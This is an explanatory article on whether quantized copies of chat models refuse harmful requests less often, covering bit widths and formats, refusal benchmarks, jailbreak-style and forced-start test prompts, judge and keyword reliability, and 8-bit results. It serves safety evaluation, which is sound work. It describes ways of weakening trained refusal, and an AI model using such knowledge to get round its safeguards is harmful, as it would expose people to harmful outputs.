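# At what bit width do quantized language models stop refusing harmful requests?

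## What is bit width, and what does lowering it do to a model?

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing each number in it with fewer bits. Developers usually train and test chat models at 16 bits per number, and this training includes teaching them to refuse harmful requests. People who run the models on their own computers often use smaller copies, at 8, 4, 3 or 2 bits. Making such a copy slightly changes nearly every number in the model, and the people who make it normally don't train it further to repair any damage. Several research groups have therefore asked whether the copies still refuse what the originals refused, and whether there is a bit width below which they stop.

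A language model takes in text as lists of numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by large tables (matrices) of numbers called weights. It ends with a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities are good. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that appears often in work on quantization, has about eight billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 14.96 GiB, according to *quantize*, the manual for the conversion tool in llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Researchers call the 16-bit original the full-precision model. The bit width of a quantized copy is the nominal number of bits that store each weight.

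### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. A code of b bits can take 2^b values, which is 256 at 8 bits but only 4 at 2 bits. The quantizer spaces that many points evenly over the range of the weights, moves each weight to the nearest point and stores the point's number. When the model runs, the program turns the codes back into ordinary numbers and calculates with those. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, writes the two steps as

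q = round(w / s) + z

ŵ = s (q − z)

Here w is the original weight, q is the stored code, s is the scale (the distance between neighbouring points), z is a whole number that sets which code stands for zero, and ŵ is the weight the quantized model uses. The rounding error is ŵ − w.

If the weights lie between −1 and 1, a b-bit grid with a point at each end has a step of 2 / (2^b − 1), and rounding moves no weight by more than half a step.

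| Bit width | Grid points | Step | Largest error | A weight of 0.55 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.553 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.333 |

At 2 bits the only values left are −1, −0.333, 0.333 and 1, so a weight of 0.01 and a weight of 0.6 become the same number. Removing one bit slightly more than doubles the step, which is the gap between neighboring values. Kurt gives the standard approximation for the rounding error: if the error is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, its variance is the step squared divided by 12. One bit fewer therefore means about four times the variance and about twice the typical error. The approximation is rougher when a few weights are very large or when the grid cuts off the ends of the range. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the step by 17, and going from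 4 to 2 multiplies it by another 5. The error grows steadily, without a jump at any width, so a sudden loss of refusal at some width would have to be explained by how the model uses its weights.

### One scale per group

In a real model, most weights lie near zero and a few are much larger, so a grid that covers a whole matrix has to stretch to the largest. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single outlier can spoil the precision of every other value that shares its scale. Suppose one weight in a matrix is 1 and all the others lie within 0.1 of zero. With 4 bits and one grid from −1 to 1, the points nearest zero are at −0.067 and 0.067, so every small weight is rounded to one of those two values and keeps only its sign.

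The usual remedy is to divide the matrix into groups of 32, 64 or 128 weights and give each group its own scale. The group with the outlier still has a coarse step, but every other group in the example gets a step of 0.013, ten times finer, at the same bit width. Some formats also store an offset for each group (a "bias" or "minimum"), which helps when the group's weights are not centred on zero. Among llama.cpp's older 4-bit formats, Q4_0 stores only a scale, while Q4_1 also stores an offset.

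### Why the nominal width misleads

Scales and offsets take up space too. A common 4-bit layout has groups of 64 weights, each group with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit bias. That adds 32 bits per 64 weights, or half a bit each, and the true average is 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32 it is 5.0. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, lists both among the builds in that study, along with an 8-bit build at 8.5 and a 4-bit floating-point format, MXFP4, at 4.25. (A build is one particular quantized copy of a model, made by one method with one set of settings.)

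Many files also mix widths, with some matrices at the advertised width and others above it. The most familiar example is Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format used in nearly every comparison of 4-bit models. According to the uploader datatab's notes on a set of model files, it uses 6 bits for half of the matrices of two types, one in the attention part of each layer and one in the feed-forward part, and 4 bits for the rest. The average is 4.89 bits per weight for Llama-3.1-8B, according to the llama.cpp manual, and 5.00 for Kaya's Q4_K_M builds of smaller models. Published figures are not always reliable. Kurt's text gives about 4.5 bits for Q4_K_M, but Kurt's file is 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out to 4.9 bits.

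The labels drift furthest from the truth at the bottom of the range. These are llama.cpp's own figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Format | Nominal bit width | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | 16 | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_L | 3 | 4.30 | 4.02 |
| Q3_K_M | 3 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
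| Q3_K_S | 3 | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 3.16 | 2.95 |

A "3-bit" Q3_K_L file is thus almost as large as a plain 4-bit build with groups of 64, and the "2-bit" Q2_K file has more than three bits per weight. A model that still refuses harmful requests as Q2_K might not refuse them at a true 2 bits. Files with the same label can also have different average bit widths. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a third party's page for a quantized copy of a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, describes a file with the great majority of its weights at the lowest width, the remaining dense matrices at 4 bits and the output layer at 8. The page notes that the lowest-width weights set the overall rate, so the file's average stays much closer to the 2-bit format's own.

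### The methods

Most studies of refusal use five quantization methods, or families of methods. The methods differ in how they place the grid and in whether they use calibration data, which is sample text that the quantizer runs through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. According to *LQ-LoRA* (2023), newer methods generally use calibration data because plain round-to-nearest had proved difficult at 4 bits and below.

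**LLM.int8()** is an 8-bit method that rounds both the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the weights multiply. It uses a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights, and it keeps about 0.1% of the feature dimensions, those with extreme activations, at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues tested it on a model with 13 billion parameters. Plain 8-bit rounding raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 12.45 to 19.08, while LLM.int8() left it at 12.45. The conversion happens as the model loads and needs no calibration data.

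**NF4**, short for 4-bit NormalFloat, comes from *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on efficient fine-tuning of large models. Its 16 levels are close together near zero, where most weights lie, and further apart at the ends, on the assumption that the weights follow a bell curve. Each block of 64 weights shares one scale, as *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) explains. An optional second step quantizes the scales, which saves about 0.37 bits per weight according to *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026). NF4 uses no calibration data either.

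**AWQ**, or activation-aware weight quantization, is based on the observation in *AWQ* (2023) that some weights matter far more than others. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025), which applies the method to a small device, reports that about 1% of weights are important. AWQ identifies these weights from the activations that calibration data produce. It enlarges them before rounding and reverses this afterwards, which reduces their relative error. All the quantized weights still have the same width, usually 4 bits, and by default each group of 128 shares a scale.

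**GPTQ** rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the rounding error. It chooses the adjustments by using calibration data to estimate how strongly the layer's output depends on each weight. Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, reported that the method quantized models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in about four GPU hours with negligible loss of accuracy. They claimed only "reasonable accuracy" at 2 bits.

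**The GGUF k-quants** are the formats from Q2_K to Q6_K in the table above; GGUF is llama.cpp's file format. They divide the weights into blocks of 256 and each block into smaller groups, and they also compress the groups' scales. Q8_0, which studies usually include as the highest bit width in the same series, is an older and simpler format with one scale for every 32 weights. The llama.cpp manual strongly recommends using an "importance matrix", a file of statistics from calibration text, but the tool runs without one, so two Q4_K_M files of the same model can contain different weights. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) remarks that these formats are widely used but have little formal documentation.

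| Method | Usual bit width | Calibration data | Mixes widths between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 8 | No | No, but keeps outlier dimensions at 16 bits |
| NF4 | 4 | No | No |
| AWQ | 3 or 4 | Yes | No |
| GPTQ | 3 or 4 | Yes | No |
| Q8_0 | 8 | No | No |
| K-quants | 2 to 6 | Optional | Yes, by default |

Storing even a few matrices at a higher bit width makes a difference. The llama.cpp change *Quantization imrovements [sic] for k_quants* raised a few matrices in the first two layers of the low-bit formats to 5 or 6 bits. For the Q2_K build of LLaMA-2, Meta's earlier model, the file grew by about half a percent and perplexity fell from 6.82 to 6.67.

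### Why people run quantized copies

People lower the bit width mainly to save memory. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB at 16 bits, more than any ordinary computer has, while llama.cpp lists the model's Q4_K_M file at 43.1 GB. Lowering the bit width also speeds up generation, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for every token and smaller weights arrive sooner. In llama.cpp's own test of the 8-billion-weight Llama model, generation rose from 29 tokens per second at 16 bits to 72 with Q4_K_M.

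Lowering the bit width does little harm to a model's ordinary abilities until the width is quite low. Kurt compared 13 formats of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not refusal. The average score was 69.47 for the original model, 69.41 for Q8_0, 69.15 for Q4_K_M and 65.49 for Q3_K_S, the smallest file in the comparison. On school mathematics alone, Q3_K_S lost 9 points, while Q4_K_M lost almost nothing.

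### Refusal as a trained behaviour

A language model is first trained on large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue text of any kind, including harmful instructions. Developers then collect harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more likely. Often they add a stage in which people or another model compare alternative replies, and training favours the preferred ones. The training data must also include harmless requests, or the model learns to decline those too.

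A developer may put a separate filter around a hosted model, but in a downloaded copy refusal usually depends on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, and quantization rounds those weights. Kaya's paper cites two earlier findings about refusal. Qi and colleagues (2025) found it concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, and Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced it to a single direction in the activations. Neither finding shows how much rounding a model can undergo before it refuses less often. To measure that, researchers send the same harmful requests to the original model and the quantized copy and compare refusal rates, the share of requests each declines. They count refusals with a list of keywords, a second model or human readers.

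Often nobody makes such a comparison before a copy goes into use. A developer tests the 16-bit model and publishes its weights, and someone else converts them with a single command. Kaya writes, without giving usage figures, that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) notes that Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library for loading open models, has LLM.int8() and NF4 built in. The library can therefore make the copy as it loads the model, without anyone testing it.

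People who check a quantized copy of a model tend to check its general quality. Abbas and colleagues say that a copy usually passes if its accuracy on tasks stays close to the original's. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) also describes quality checks coming first, with safety tests later "if at all". Developers sometimes make the copies themselves. The Qwen team's guide, *llama.cpp*, shows how to measure a copy's perplexity and says the team usually produces 4-, 5-, 6- and 8-bit versions and withholds mixtures that do not work.

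In a few cases, the official release is a low-bit model. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, a third party's page of converted files, describes a 4-bit build made to match the 4-bit weights that the developer, Moonshot, published. Outside researchers may have no 16-bit original to compare such a model with.

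## How is refusal counted, and how far can the count be trusted?

To compare a quantized model's refusal rate with the original's, researchers need a set of harmful requests and a way of deciding which replies are refusals. Both choices affect the measured result, sometimes more than quantization does.

### The requests

Abbas and colleagues and Kadadekar both used AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The instructions cover themes such as cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination and threats. The original paper lists 500, while Abbas and colleagues used 520. The instructions are blunt, and most safety-trained models refuse them when asked directly. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that all of them are commands, although models sometimes respond differently when the same request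 is phrased as a question.

When requests are blunt, a refusal rate can fail to show how quantization changes a model. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of AdvBench requests at full precision. A quantized copy could come much closer to complying and still refuse nearly all of them. TinyLlama-1.1B refused only 1.2% at full precision, so its rate could hardly fall further. AdvBench is also older than all the models in the study, so they might have memorised it in training, but two statistical checks found no sign that memorised requests drove refusal.

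*HarmBench* (2024) is a standard test for comparing attacks and defences, and it has its own classifier for replies. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the test includes plain requests, requests that involve copyright or images, and "contextual" requests that place the harmful aim in a realistic story or situation. Models comply more readily with contextual requests.

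SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics. Xie and colleagues balanced the topics because ten earlier sets combined had about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. They also reworded each request in 20 ways, with slang, misspellings, persuasion, ciphers and other languages, which added 8,800 prompts.

WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, the tricks people use to get past refusal. Kaya used 200 of its harmful prompts for development and another 400 for the main test. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the 400 at full precision, so its compliance rate had room to rise or fall a long way.

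A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on these harmful prompts. *XSTest* (2023) therefore tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Its 250 safe prompts resemble harmful ones on the surface, the way a question about how to "blow up" a balloon does. WildJailbreak also has harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and Kaya used 210 of them.

### Three ways to label a reply

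The cheapest method is a keyword list. A program searches the reply for phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "as an AI" and counts a refusal if it finds one. The second method is a judge, a language model or classifier that reads the reply and labels it. Some judges are general chat models with written instructions, and others, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, are models trained for this task. The third method is human annotation, which researchers treat as the reference but can rarely afford in bulk. Abbas and colleagues generated 12,480 replies to AdvBench and had people label 90 of them.

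These methods don't all measure the same thing. Xie and colleagues count a reply as "fulfilment" if it gives substantial help with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology. They count everything else as refusal, including a reply that begins "Sure, here is my response" and then offers nothing useful. A keyword list would get both cases wrong. Kadadekar labelled replies with both a keyword search and a judge, and for one build, Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, the two refusal rates differed by 65 points.

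The definition of refusal matters most for badly damaged models, which may produce nonsense. A keyword list counts nonsense as a failure to refuse, but under SORRY-Bench's definition it is a refusal because it doesn't help anyone do harm. The same broken 2-bit model could therefore have a refusal rate near 0% or near 100%. It is safer to report both the refusal rate and the rate of harmful compliance, which is the share of replies that supply some or all of the harmful content. Kaya gives incoherent replies their own label because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

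### How many refusals does a keyword list miss?

Abbas and colleagues tested how much such instruments distort the apparent effect of quantization. They ran each of eight chat models from five families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at full precision (float16), at 8 bits with LLM.int8() and at 4 bits with NF4. Every version responded to the same 520 AdvBench prompts. The models always chose the most probable next token and stopped after 64 tokens.

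The researchers' first detector looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of each reply. Two annotators then labelled a sample of 90 replies, and the detector had found only 15 of the 45 refusals in it. The misses had two main causes. One family of models wrote words like "can't" with a curly apostrophe, while the keyword list had a straight one. Other replies opened with a long preamble, so the refusal began after the 200th character.

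That sample was deliberately difficult. It included 20 replies that showed one of these two faults, and the researchers over-sampled replies that their instruments classified differently. Outside those 20 replies, the detector found 60% of the refusals. Over all the AdvBench replies, it flagged 91% as many refusals as a corrected version that converts curly apostrophes and searches the whole reply. A study using the same faulty detector would therefore usually miss far fewer than two thirds of its refusals.

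The table compares the instruments with the human labels on this difficult sample.

| Instrument | Target | Share of true cases found | Share of its positive labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original keyword list | Refusal | 33.3% | 68.2% |
| Corrected keyword list | Refusal | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| WildGuard | Refusal | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| WildGuard | Harmful compliance | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Harmful compliance | 57.1% | 48.5% |

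WildGuard did much better than Llama Guard, though with so few replies each figure could be off by ten points or more. The human labels are shaky too. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.380 when they chose among four labels and 0.425 when they only separated refusals from everything else. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators settled their differences afterwards, but another pair might have settled them differently.

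### How reliable are the judges?

Training a judge on human labels helps. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 labels and found that 7-billion-parameter judges trained on them agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as well as much larger models. But an error rate approaching 20% is still large compared with a change of a few percentage points in the refusal rate.

To check a judge, Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them. The replies came from a forced start, a test that supplies the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. The judge agreed with Kaya's labels on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models in the study, with kappas between 0.50 and 0.60. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful.

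Much of that gap came from replies cut off at the study's limit of 128 tokens. Many opened cautiously and had only begun to comply. The judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained harmful content, while the human labels also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver it. This difference also affected the estimated effect of quantization. From the original to the 4-bit build, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points under the judge and by 19.4 under the human labels, although the interval around the human figure runs from 6 to 33. The limit may matter less for plain requests. When Abbas and colleagues raised theirs from 64 to 256 tokens for two models, at most three keyword labels changed for each model at each bit width.

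A second judge is a useful check, but it can share the first one's mistakes. Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies that a smaller model, gemma3:12b, had already judged. The two agreed on 89.9% of replies overall, with a kappa of 0.873, and on 91.1% of the AdvBench replies. Most disagreements were over harmful content wrapped in disclaimers, which Claude judged more strictly. The study had no human annotators, and Kadadekar acknowledges that the two judges may share blind spots.

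### What if the error changes with the bit width?

A poor detector can still be good enough for a comparison if it is equally poor on both models. Abbas and colleagues show this with a short formula. Let π be the true refusal rate. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of refusals that it labels as refusals, and c its specificity, the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else. The measured refusal rate m is then

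m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

With f for the full-precision model and q for the quantized one, the measured change is

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f) π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

The first term is the true change multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If the detector does better than chance, this multiplier is between 0 and 1, so the term can shrink the change but can't reverse it. The other two terms are zero when sensitivity and specificity are the same at both widths. Suppose sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.95 at both widths, and true refusal falls from 90% to 80%. The multiplier is 0.75, so the measured drop is 7.5 percentage points instead of 10.

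Now suppose that refusal doesn't change at all. Both models truly refuse 90% of requests and specificity is 0.95 for both, but sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.80 because the quantized model words its refusals differently:

- Full precision: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.860
- Quantized: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.725

The detector reports a 13.5-point drop in refusal that did not happen.

Quantization can plausibly change how a model words its refusals, which would lead a fixed list of phrases to miss some of them. Kadadekar found that the builds whose refusal rates fell the most also tended to open their replies in more varied ways and to write longer refusal-like text. Some of that variety may come from replies that no longer refuse, but the rest would make the list more likely to miss a refusal.

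Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, found a similar detector failure in another setting. They put long filler text before each harmful request, then discarded most of the model's cache, the stored intermediate results for text it has already processed. They kept the weights the same in both conditions, so their figures don't measure the effect of bit width. For Qwen2.5-3B, the refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keywords but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by HarmBench's classifier. A person then read the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, which decline to help without using a standard phrase.

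### How much of the 4-bit drop is real?

The refusal rate measured with the corrected keyword list fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits for the eight small models together. Abbas and colleagues used their human labels to estimate how much of this drop was real. They sorted all the replies into four groups by whether the keyword list found a refusal and whether Llama Guard found harm. They used the labelled replies to estimate what share of each group were truly refusals and what share were harmful, then weighted those estimates by the size of each group at each bit width.

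| Measure | Full precision | 4-bit (NF4) | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected keyword list | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| "Safe" verdicts, Llama Guard 3 | 65.2% | 61.7% | −3.5 |
| Refusal, corrected with human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, corrected with human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

Of the 4.7-point drop in refusals counted by keyword, about 2.6 points were harmful compliance and 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm. The remaining 1.1 points were replies that the annotators would still have called refusals but the keyword detector missed. Counting the whole drop as new harmful replies would overstate the harm by about 80%.

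The estimate assumes that the labelled replies in each group are typical of the group, and that within a group, a 4-bit reply is as likely to be harmful as a full-precision one. It depends mostly on the second assumption. If the harmful share within every group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The researchers had only 51 labelled replies to check this. The estimated difference in those replies was 4.9 points, with an interval from −23 to 31, which is too wide to show whether the assumption holds. The published interval for the rise in harmful compliance, 1.7 to 3.5 points, is narrow only because it was calculated as if the assumption were true.

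The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The corrected keyword list, Llama Guard and WildGuard all show the 4-bit models becoming less safe on average. Forming the groups with WildGuard instead of Llama Guard gave a similar rise in harmful compliance, 3.0 points.

### How many prompts does a study need?

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a quantized model stops refusing 20 requests and starts refusing 20 others, its refusal rate stays the same although 40 labels have changed. The shift is the change in the refusal rate, which is zero in this example. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction.

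Churn, the share of prompts whose label changes, is weak evidence of damage on its own. Under a forced start, Kaya found that 10.1% of prompts changed label in the 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, but the rate of harmful replies moved by only 1.2 points, well within chance. Labels also change between runs of the same model if it samples its words at random, as deployed models usually do. Two such runs of the full-precision Llama-3.2-3B gave different labels for 18.9% of prompts.

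To test whether quantization shifted the refusal rate, researchers look at the prompts on which the original and quantized models received different labels. If quantization had no overall effect, each changed label would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. If a quantized model loses 30 refusals and gains 10 among 520 prompts, that probability is about 2 in 1,000.

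The shift is (30 − 10) / 520, or 3.8 points. With b refusals lost, c gained and n prompts, its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which comes to 1.2 points here. The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so the drop is 3.8 points, give or take 2.4. Pairing the prompts makes a real difference. If the original refused 468 prompts and a researcher compared the two totals as if they came from unrelated sets of prompts, the margin would be 3.9 points and the interval would just include zero.

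With only 100 prompts and the same rates of change, the model would lose about six refusals and gain two. The margin of error would grow to 5.4 points, and chance alone would often produce a split at least this uneven (p = 0.29). A study would need about 400 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift.

In one of Kaya's checks, the result depended on the number of prompts. The check used a 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B that carried the same rounding error as the 4-bit build, so the two should have behaved almost identically. On 150 prompts, the copy shifted by 0.7 points and the 4-bit build by 4.7, but on all 562 prompts they shifted by 4.8 and 6.2. Kadadekar used 468 safety prompts per build, but only some of them measured refusal, because the set also covered truthfulness and bias. That is enough to detect a loss of tens of points, but not a loss of two or three.

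Reworded versions of a request add less information than the same number of different requests, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse another. Kaya therefore treated all versions of a SORRY-Bench question as one cluster when calculating the intervals.

Studies that test many models risk the opposite error, a false positive. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is about a third. Both Kaya and Abbas et al. use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

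A non-significant result doesn't show that refusal is unchanged, because the study may have been too small to detect a change. Kaya accepts that a build behaves like its original only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero. A build that meets this standard can still comply with a few more harmful requests per hundred than the original.

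## Do 8-bit models refuse as often as the originals?

Most 8-bit models refuse harmful requests about as often as their full-precision originals. Three studies have compared the two in small open models, and the refusal rate changed clearly in only one, SmolLM2-1.7B. It refused more often at 8 bits, and its 8-bit method rounded other values as well as the weights.

### Small shifts under a forced start

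Kaya made 8-bit copies of three models mainly as a control for the 4-bit copies. The 8-bit copies nearly matched the originals on one measure of general quality. The log-likelihood each copy gave to its original's replies to 200 harmless prompts differed from the original's by at most 0.002 per token.

The main test was a forced start on 562 harmful requests, with the first eight tokens supplied. A judge labelled the replies.

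| Model | Shift in harmful replies, in points | Prompts whose label changed | Replies identical to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | 9.6% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 10.1% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | 3.0% | 7% |

All three 95% intervals for the shift include zero. The text of the replies changed far more than the rate of harmful replies did. For Qwen2.5-3B, the percentages imply that about 29 replies became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

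Kaya ran the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B again on 100 prompts and got identical replies, token for token, so the software did not cause these differences. Kaya attributes them to the models always choosing the most probable next token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, and everything after that point may differ. Under a forced start, many replies are also close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so one early token can decide the label.

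These 8-bit results rely only on the judge, because Kaya labelled only original and 4-bit replies by hand. The judge understated Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 4 bits compared with Kaya's labels, and it could have done the same at 8 bits.

Kaya also tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts without supplying the start of the reply. The 8-bit copy complied 1.3 percentage points less often than the original (95% interval for the difference: −3.8 to +1.0). The 4-bit copy's compliance changed greatly on the same prompts, so the test could detect a large change.

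A second 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, in llama.cpp's Q8_0 format, complied 2.8 points less often than its original on these prompts. The drop is significant on its own (p = 0.027), but not after Holm's correction for the four comparisons that Kaya made with llama.cpp files (p = 0.11). No 8-bit copy in the study changed significantly after correction, so Kaya recommends 8 bits to anyone with enough memory.

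### The Q8_0 files and two other tests

Kadadekar compared Q8_0 files with a higher-precision baseline in four models, using ordinary requests and jailbreaks rather than a forced start. The judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points. In Q6_K, which uses fewer bits, it changed by at most 1.8 points across six models, so the 2.6-point change doesn't look like the start of a decline.

The 2.6-point change also probably amounts to only about six prompts. Nearly all the refusal changes in the paper are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each build answered about 220 refusal prompts. If six labels changed in one direction and none in the other, McNemar's test would give p = 0.03. If seven changed in one direction and one in the other, the net change would be the same but p would be 0.07.

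The study covered six models but has Q8_0 comparisons for only four. Kadadekar measured changes from the float16 model where one was available and otherwise from the highest precision in the series. Q8_0 was therefore probably the baseline for the other two models, so their results at lower bit widths would show the change from 8 bits rather than from the original.

Kadadekar rejected none of the Q8_0 files but listed the format as "review only". The study's main warning category covers files whose refusal rate drops by at least 10 points while quality holds, so a file's refusal rate could drop by several points without the file falling into that category.

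Results for other kinds of models and requests agree but are less detailed. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested whether five models refused harmful medical requests. According to Abbas and colleagues, the study found that 8-bit GPTQ preserved safety.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the developer's own test of the original model against a copy in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The original refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, and the FP8 copy 89.7%. Both complied with about 81.5% of harmless requests, so the copy was not simply declining everything. However, the copy also used an 8-bit cache for text it had already processed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of quantizing the weights.

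### The model that refused more often

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with LLM.int8(), and seven showed no significant change in how often they refused AdvBench requests. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, refused more often at 8 bits. Measured with the corrected keyword list, its refusal rate rose 10.2 percentage points from 63.1% at full precision. The rise was 12.3 points when measured with WildGuard, the more accurate judge in the study.

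Average refusal across all eight models, measured by the keyword list, also rose, from 58.0% to 59.4%. This one model's 10.2-point rise accounts for 1.3 points of that 1.4-point increase. Average harmful compliance, corrected with human labels, fell by 1.0 point. The published interval for that drop, 0.6 to 1.4 points, depends on the same assumption as the interval for the 4-bit estimate.

SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate also had the most room to change. At full precision it was near the middle of the range, while the other seven models refused either less than 15% of the requests or more than 90%. Quantization could have disturbed several models to the same degree but noticeably changed the refusal rate only in SmolLM2-1.7B.

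The 8-bit models refused harmless requests about as often as the originals. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the average refusal rate rose from 18.6% to 19.6%, and no model's rate changed by more than 3.6 percentage points. SmolLM2-1.7B's extra refusals were therefore mostly refusals of harmful requests, at least on these two sets of prompts.

### Why one prompt can affect the reply to another

Programs often process several prompts together in a batch to save time. The other prompts in the batch shouldn't affect a model's reply, and at full precision they rarely do. They affect it far more often under LLM.int8(), because it rounds the activations as well as the weights.

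The effect starts with rounding. A processor rounds slightly each time it adds two numbers, so adding a long list in a different order can change the last digits of the total. That order can depend on the batch size. At full precision, the difference usually stays tiny.

Rounding to 8 bits can make a tiny difference between two activations much larger. Suppose the largest activation in a row is 12.7, so the 8-bit values are 0.1 apart. An activation of 0.3499 rounds to 0.3, while one of 0.3501 rounds to 0.4. The difference has grown from 0.0002 to 0.1, and it carries into the next layer. After many layers, the change may be enough to affect which token the model picks.

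Some 8-bit schemes let prompts in the same batch affect each other more directly. *Quantamination* (2026) describes one in which all the activations in a batch share a step size, calculated as their range divided by 255. If the activations run from −1 to 1, the step is 0.008. Adding one prompt with activations from −20 to 20 raises it to 0.157 for every prompt in the batch. LLM.int8() avoids this by giving each row of activations its own step size. However, it selects the outlier dimensions to keep at 16 bits based on the whole batch, so one prompt could in principle change how the model processes another.

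To find out which step was responsible, Abbas and colleagues used 500 multiple-choice questions from HaluEval, in which the model chooses between a correct answer and a false one. They rearranged the batches for six models. For three models, they also added padding, the filler tokens that make short prompts as long as longer ones. Then they repeated both tests with two altered versions of LLM.int8(). One rounded every activation, including the outliers, and the other kept nearly all activations at 16 bits.

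| Setting | Most choices changed by rearranging the batch | Most choices changed by padding |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| LLM.int8(), normal settings | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| LLM.int8(), all activations rounded | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| LLM.int8(), activations kept at 16 bits | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| NF4 (4-bit weights, 16-bit activations) | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The effect disappeared when the activations stayed at 16 bits, and it remained in five of the six models when the method no longer selected outliers. Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause it. The experiment can't show how much selecting outliers adds to the effect under normal settings.

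Rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantizing from full precision to 8 bits did. In two of the six models, it changed more answers than quantization did. Repeating a run with identical batches changed no answers, so a researcher who checked LLM.int8() by running the same script twice could miss the effect of batching.

### Does the exception survive a new order?

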